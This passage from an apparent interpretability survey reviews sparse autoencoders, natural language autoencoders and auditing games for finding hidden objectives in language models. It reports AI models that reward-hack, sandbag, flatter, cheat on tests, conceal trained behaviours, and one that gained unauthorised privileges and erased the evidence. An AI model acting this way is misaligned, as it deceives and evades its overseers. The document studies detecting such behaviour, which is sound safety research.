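score = 3/(1/f + 1/i + 1/c)

A zero on any scale makes the total zero. In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen, Gemma had a latent for alcohol turned up and was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The ratings were 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. In another example, Gemma had a latent for China turned up and was asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama. It described Beijing, and the reply scored 0 because it did not answer the question.

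AxBench reports that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, and was much more effective than LoRA, which fine-tunes the model by training small additional weight matrices. Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions.

The descriptions of the SAE latents in AxBench came from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models generated them automatically. If a description is wrong, the judge looks for the wrong concept in the reply. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but GPT-4o had wrongly described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

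#### Selecting latents by output or by label

Arad and colleagues replied in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if you select the right latents. They proposed an output score, which ranks latents by their effect on what the model writes rather than by the texts that activate them. A latent that reliably detects baseball may do little to make the model mention the sport.

Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents mainly with labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each combination of latent and tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the latent was active on more than a certain share of its tokens. They then scored the predictions by

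F = 2·TP/(2·TP + c·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts where the latent correctly predicted the tag, FP the number where it predicted the tag wrongly, and FN the number of tagged posts it missed. The factor c makes scores for rare and common tags comparable. With their settings, c is about 10 for a tag that occurs on 1% of posts, so false positives count heavily. They dropped tags with too few posts and latents with a low output score, then kept the 50 best pairs.

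On Gemma 2 9B, the latents selected this way scored far higher than the SAEs in AxBench. For several forums, they came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen used public SAEs without retraining them, so the improvement came from information that people and a language model supplied afterwards, not from better unsupervised learning.

Part of this information is in the names. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, probably because a word like "baseball" is easier to follow than a long description. But the selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so better names explain only part of the improvement. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the benefit of selection came from matching latents to labels.

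Jørgensen and Hansen also used the judge's ratings to choose a steering strength for each latent from 20 values, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all latents. They tuned other settings of their procedure using the judge's ratings too, but kept one of the two layers and several forums out of this tuning.

The comparison with LoRA is less reliable than it looks because the LoRA score comes from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, so LoRA might have too. The procedure also keeps only concepts for which it found a well-matching latent, whereas LoRA can be trained on any concept with examples. In addition, Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with public SAEs.

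The judge also introduces error, which may have unfairly lowered the SAEs' scores. One latent matched the tag "training", and steering with it filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. The judge scored this reply 0 on whether it included the concept, although the reply, useless as a drawing, was clearly about a kind of training. A small trial with students suggested that people would rate some replies more generously than the judge did, but it gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

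### What a fair comparison would hold equal

All these tests start from concepts that a person has named, which favours methods that can fit their directions to labels. If the network divides up its information differently from the researcher, an SAE may describe the network well and still score badly. To reduce this problem, Makelov and colleagues let several latents stand for one attribute and chose attributes that earlier work had found inside GPT-2. They still list the imposed attributes as a central limitation, along with the rigid form of the sentences.

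This objection is strongest against tests of whether one latent matches one concept. It is weaker against the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, whose probes could combine 128 latents, and against MIB, where the mask could select any number of latents. A dictionary that merely divided the same information differently should have done reasonably well on both.

The training data also matters, as the SAEs trained on sentences from a single task showed. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE on the base version of GPT-4o and then continued on conversations, following advice from Bricken and colleagues that SAEs for chat models should learn from chat data. An SAE trained only on the base model would be at a disadvantage if tested on a chat model, so a poor result would be weak evidence against the method. But adapting the training data in this way requires knowing what the SAE will be used for.

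Probes and SAEs also require different resources. A probe needs labels for each concept but almost no computation. Shi and colleagues estimate that training a dictionary takes hours for a small model, while a full public collection of SAEs took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's SAE processed 136 billion tokens in its main training run and 7.7 billion more during fine-tuning. Someone who uses a public SAE doesn't need to do this training and can also use existing descriptions of its latents.

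A developer who has to train the SAE can recover the cost only if it makes each later concept cheaper. If the SAE costs D, and it reduces the cost of handling one concept from a to b, it pays for itself after

n = D/(a − b)

concepts. With invented numbers, an SAE that costs $100,000 and saves $50 of labelling per concept breaks even after 2,000 concepts. But b is not zero, since researchers who want a particular concept still need labels to find and test its latents. Jørgensen and Hansen obtained theirs for free from Stack Exchange users, but even so they required at least 50 posts per tag. Kantamneni and colleagues gave both kinds of probe the same number of labels, from 2 to 1,024, and the SAE probes brought no advantage at any size. If that result holds generally, a − b is close to zero for classifying text by a known concept, and no number of such concepts would repay the cost of the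 SAE.

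## Finding concepts nobody has labelled

A researcher who wants to know what makes people click on headlines can't start by training a probe, because they don't yet know which concept to label. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are good at finding such concepts, even if other methods are better at detecting or steering known ones. They wrote after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given SAE research a lower priority because of negative results on known concepts.

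They use "unknown" to mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks.

Errors in the dictionary also matter less for discovery than for detection. If a latent is active on only half of the headlines that express surprise, a detector that relies on it will miss the other half. But a researcher who reads the headlines that activate it can still recognise what they have in common, label every headline for surprise and then discard the latent.

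This argument works better for false leads than for omissions, because researchers can check a false lead but have nothing to check when a concept is missing from the dictionary. An SAE that lacks latents for many concepts people can name probably also lacks latents for some that nobody has thought of, so the losses on known concepts matter for discovery too.

Peng and colleagues also drew their distinction by sorting existing results. They acknowledge that someone who cares more about working with known concepts, for example to make a model less sycophantic, could accept the distinction and still see little reason to work on SAEs.

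### Hypotheses about text

One of their main examples is HypotheSAEs, which several of the same researchers developed. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with texts that each have a known outcome, such as headlines and their click rates. The method then works as follows:

1. An existing model converts each text into an embedding, a single vector of 1,536 numbers. The researchers train an SAE with about a thousand latents on these vectors.
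2. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until, say, 20 latents remain.
3. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best predicts how strongly other texts activate the latent.
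4. GPT-4o mini labels held-out texts according to each description, and a new regression tests whether these labels predict the outcome.

Nobody names a concept beforehand, but the click data determine which latents people examine. The supervision comes in step 2, from labels for the outcome rather than for a concept.

A latent may predict clicks even though its description doesn't. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much can be lost in this way. Let Z be 1 if the latent is active and C be 1 if the text fits the description. Let S be the absolute difference in average outcome between texts where a variable is 1 and texts where it is 0. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

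|S(C) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − p) / min(P(C = 0), P(Z = 0))

where p is the share of active texts that fit the description or the share of fitting texts that are active, whichever is smaller. Suppose S(Z) is 0.16, p is 0.9, and the latent and the concept each occur in 10% of texts. The limit is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so S(C) is at least 0.05. If p is only 0.8, the limit is 0.22, which guarantees nothing. The description may still predict the outcome, but only the test in step 4 can show that.

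The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with a topic model (BERTopic) and two methods in which language models propose hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many of the 20 were significant on held-out texts when all were included in the same regression.

| Method | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Speeches in Congress and party | Cost for the speeches |
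|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

The comparison partly favoured HypotheSAEs because HypoGeniC used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to propose its hypotheses. The count also favours methods whose hypotheses differ from one another. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation in ratings (78%, compared with 76% for HypotheSAEs), but some of its hypotheses practically restated the rating, such as that the reviewer was disappointed with the overall experience. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and rude staff.

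HypotheSAEs also added to earlier findings. Batista and Ross (2024) had used a language model to develop five hypotheses about the same headlines. Those hypotheses predicted the more popular of two headlines with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUROC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

These hypotheses still rest on correlations. The website randomly showed each reader one of two headlines for an article, so the headline caused the difference in clicks. But headlines that express surprise may also differ in length or tone, which could also affect clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this by letting the researcher name other variables to account for when selecting latents. Writing pairs of headlines that differ only in surprise and showing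 them to new readers would be a more direct test.

### Latents that change between two models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a similar search to explain a change in GPT-4o's behaviour. Fine-tuning the model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. One fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The researchers looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning.

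They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining text, then ran it on both versions of the model. For each latent j, they computed

Δⱼ = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before fine-tuning

over 44 prompts that tend to bring out the malicious behaviour. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases, steered GPT-4o with each one, and selected the ten that made it most malicious while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

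The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their malicious behaviour. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. The toxic persona latent had the tenth-largest increase in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so the researchers could not have identified these ten from the size of the increase alone.

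The SAE's training was unsupervised, but the search was supervised. The researchers knew which models were malicious and averaged each latent's increase over nine of them. They also had prompts that elicited the behaviour and an automated grader that detected it. When they ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. They don't know how to do the steering step without a known misbehaviour to measure.

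Once found, such a latent can serve as an early warning. The toxic persona latent became substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the models still scored zero on the test for malicious answers. Mild misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single latents made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers malicious and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of such answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

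### From a candidate to a tested claim

The name "toxic persona" is a hypothesis about what the latent represents. The passages that activate it would also fit "offensive language" or "dialogue in fiction", and steering with it doesn't show which name is right. A researcher could combine the unsupervised search with contrast pairs to find out:

1. **Propose a candidate.** Rank the latents by their increase in models fine-tuned on bad advice. Set aside the models fine-tuned on insecure code, along with half of the test prompts.
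2. **Name it.** Read the passages that activate the latent most strongly and write down the best name together with its rivals.
3. **Build new contrast pairs.** Have a malicious and a decent character answer the same questions at similar length. In some pairs, the malicious character is polite and the decent one swears. If the latent is active for the decent character who swears, "offensive language" is the better name. Otherwise, take the difference in means over the pairs as a direction for the persona, much as researchers do for persona vectors.
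4. **Intervene on held-out cases.** Remove this direction from the activations of the insecure-code models and measure how often they give malicious answers to the unused prompts. Do the same with random directions and with a direction for offensive language.

Suppose removing the persona direction reduces malicious answers from 20% to 4%, while removing a random direction reduces them only to 19% and removing the offensive-language direction only to 17% (these numbers are invented). This result would support the persona explanation, because the experiment could have produced evidence against it. If removing the offensive-language direction also reduced malicious answers to 4%, the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

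Step 3 brings back the risk of confounds that comes with contrast pairs. But the researcher now has a list of likely confounds, because the rival names came from the passages that activated the latent.

Wang and colleagues carried out the first two steps and part of the fourth. They used the same 44 prompts to select latents and to measure how well these controlled the behaviour, so their main steering result was not a held-out test. When they later steered with the ten latents on a broader set of prompts, the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closer to a full test. It extracts a persona subspace before training any misaligned model, compares it with random subspaces of the same dimension, and tests whether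 the effect comes from the persona or from its style. Finding the subspace beforehand is stronger evidence that it helps cause the misbehaviour, because a direction taken from a misaligned model might be only a by-product.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In these studies, the researchers knew what misbehaviour they wanted to explain, but an auditor may not know whether a model misbehaves at all. Auditing games simulate this situation by giving investigators a model with a hidden behaviour and asking them to identify it.

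Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to tell how much an SAE or any other single tool contributes, and the same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. In another auditing exercise, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), investigators had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to the models' text alone was not enough.

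Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods for each. In each attempt, Haiku could chat with the model and use one additional tool before submitting ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, and Haiku had 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

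With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. It had another language model write the beginnings of many texts, which the target continued without the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which also don't use activations, sampled users' messages or supplied the first words of the target's answers. They reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

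SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model. Tools that read or changed activations helped on average with models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made the investigator slightly worse when the training against confession was stronger. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success overall, to 22.3%, because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour.

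The SAE made a large difference on one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where latents related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. But two text-only tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model. The researchers had also used this model, among others, while developing their tools.

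The SAE's poor overall result may partly reflect how the investigator used it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The SAE tool also listed the latents active in the target without comparing them with those of the original Llama. Wang and colleagues' search depended on this comparison, so the benchmark gives little evidence of how useful SAEs are to an auditor who has both models.

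### Activations described in plain language

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, describe an activation in words without a dictionary of latents. One modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation x into a passage of text. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation x̂. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained both on activations from ordinary web text. After a supervised first phase, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

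−‖x − x̂‖²

and the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. No one labels concepts in this second phase. Activation oracles, another kind of reader, need more supervision. They learn to answer questions about activations, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), so somebody has to supply questions with correct answers.

A description can include false statements without losing reward. Suppose the reconstructor produces the same activation from "a favourable film review" and "a favourable film review written by a teacher". Both descriptions get the same reward, even if nothing in the activation indicates a teacher. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this problem comes from the objective itself, so a larger model would not remove it.

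A description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a study by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

Anthropic has nevertheless used NLAs to audit its models before release. Bazzani and Mossing recount that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained privileges it should not have had and then removed the evidence, which the NLA described as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript already showed what Mythos Preview had done. The NLA added an account of its motive, but there is no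 independent record of the model's reasons to check this against.

Bazzani and Mossing therefore built tests with known answers for Qwen3 8B. In one set, the NLA described four to eight activations from a text, and Qwen used the descriptions to guess the author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen guessed more accurately from the descriptions than from the text, so its activations contained information that it could not easily report.

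They also changed the method to reduce false statements. In a short final phase of training, a language model rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they applied the same supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for two tasks, determining a book's period and revealing how Qwen solved mathematical problems. One possible reason is that a verbalizer can do well at reconstruction by repeating the text that produced the activation, from which an auditor learns nothing new. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this problem, text inversion, the usual objection to methods that describe activations in words.

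Fine-tuned secrets avoid this problem because they do not appear in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word, then used an NLA to describe the differences. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. An NLA could also recover the purpose of fine-tuning before the model had written anything, because the most informative positions came before the user's prompt. As in the OpenAI study, the results depend heavily on the comparison with an original model.

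### Whether reading the outputs is enough

The main objection to all these methods is that an auditor could find the same things with less effort by reading what the model writes or by asking it questions. AuditBench supports this objection, and so does one of OpenAI's own experiments, in which Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models to give bad answers. Some of these models wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona". Someone reading that reasoning could have proposed the persona explanation without an SAE. The researchers report that SAEs let them progress faster than simpler methods based on activations, but they did not test whether reading alone would have been enough.

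In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the hidden attributes much more accurately from the text than Qwen did from the NLA's descriptions. An auditor of a small model can therefore often get more accurate results by giving the model's transcripts to a stronger model than by using an NLA. This isn't possible when the audited model is the strongest available.

Activations may also contain little information about some of the questions auditors ask. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Its performance did not improve after early training or with any of their changes to the method. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether editing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

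Having a language model read every text is not always cheaper, though. In the comparison on speeches in Congress, NLParam, which has a language model check its hypotheses against every training text, cost about 54 times as much as HypotheSAEs, even though it received only 20,000 of the 114,000 speeches. An SAE computes all its latents for a text in one step, so a language model is needed only to describe and test a few selected latents. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* also argues that analysing large collections of model outputs with language models alone is hard to scale. NLAs lack this advantage because describing every token of a long transcript is too expensive. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the cost by averaging activations over many tokens. This made fabricated information easier to detect as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the fabrication,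 but it made a secret word harder to recover.

The evidence is mixed on whether access to activations helps in comparing two models. Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a language model access to the differences in activations before and after fine-tuning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, it identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. NLAs applied to activation differences also detected emergent misalignment better than a text-only method, though they did worse than the best methods for comparing models. However, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf and colleagues, 2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

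AuditBench may also favour reading outputs because of how its researchers built it. They confirmed that, when given suitable prompts, every model showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, so an investigator who tries enough different prompts can expect to see it. The benchmark contains no model whose misbehaviour is too rare to appear in ordinary testing, as it was in the OpenAI models whose toxic persona latent became more active while their test scores for misbehaviour were still zero.
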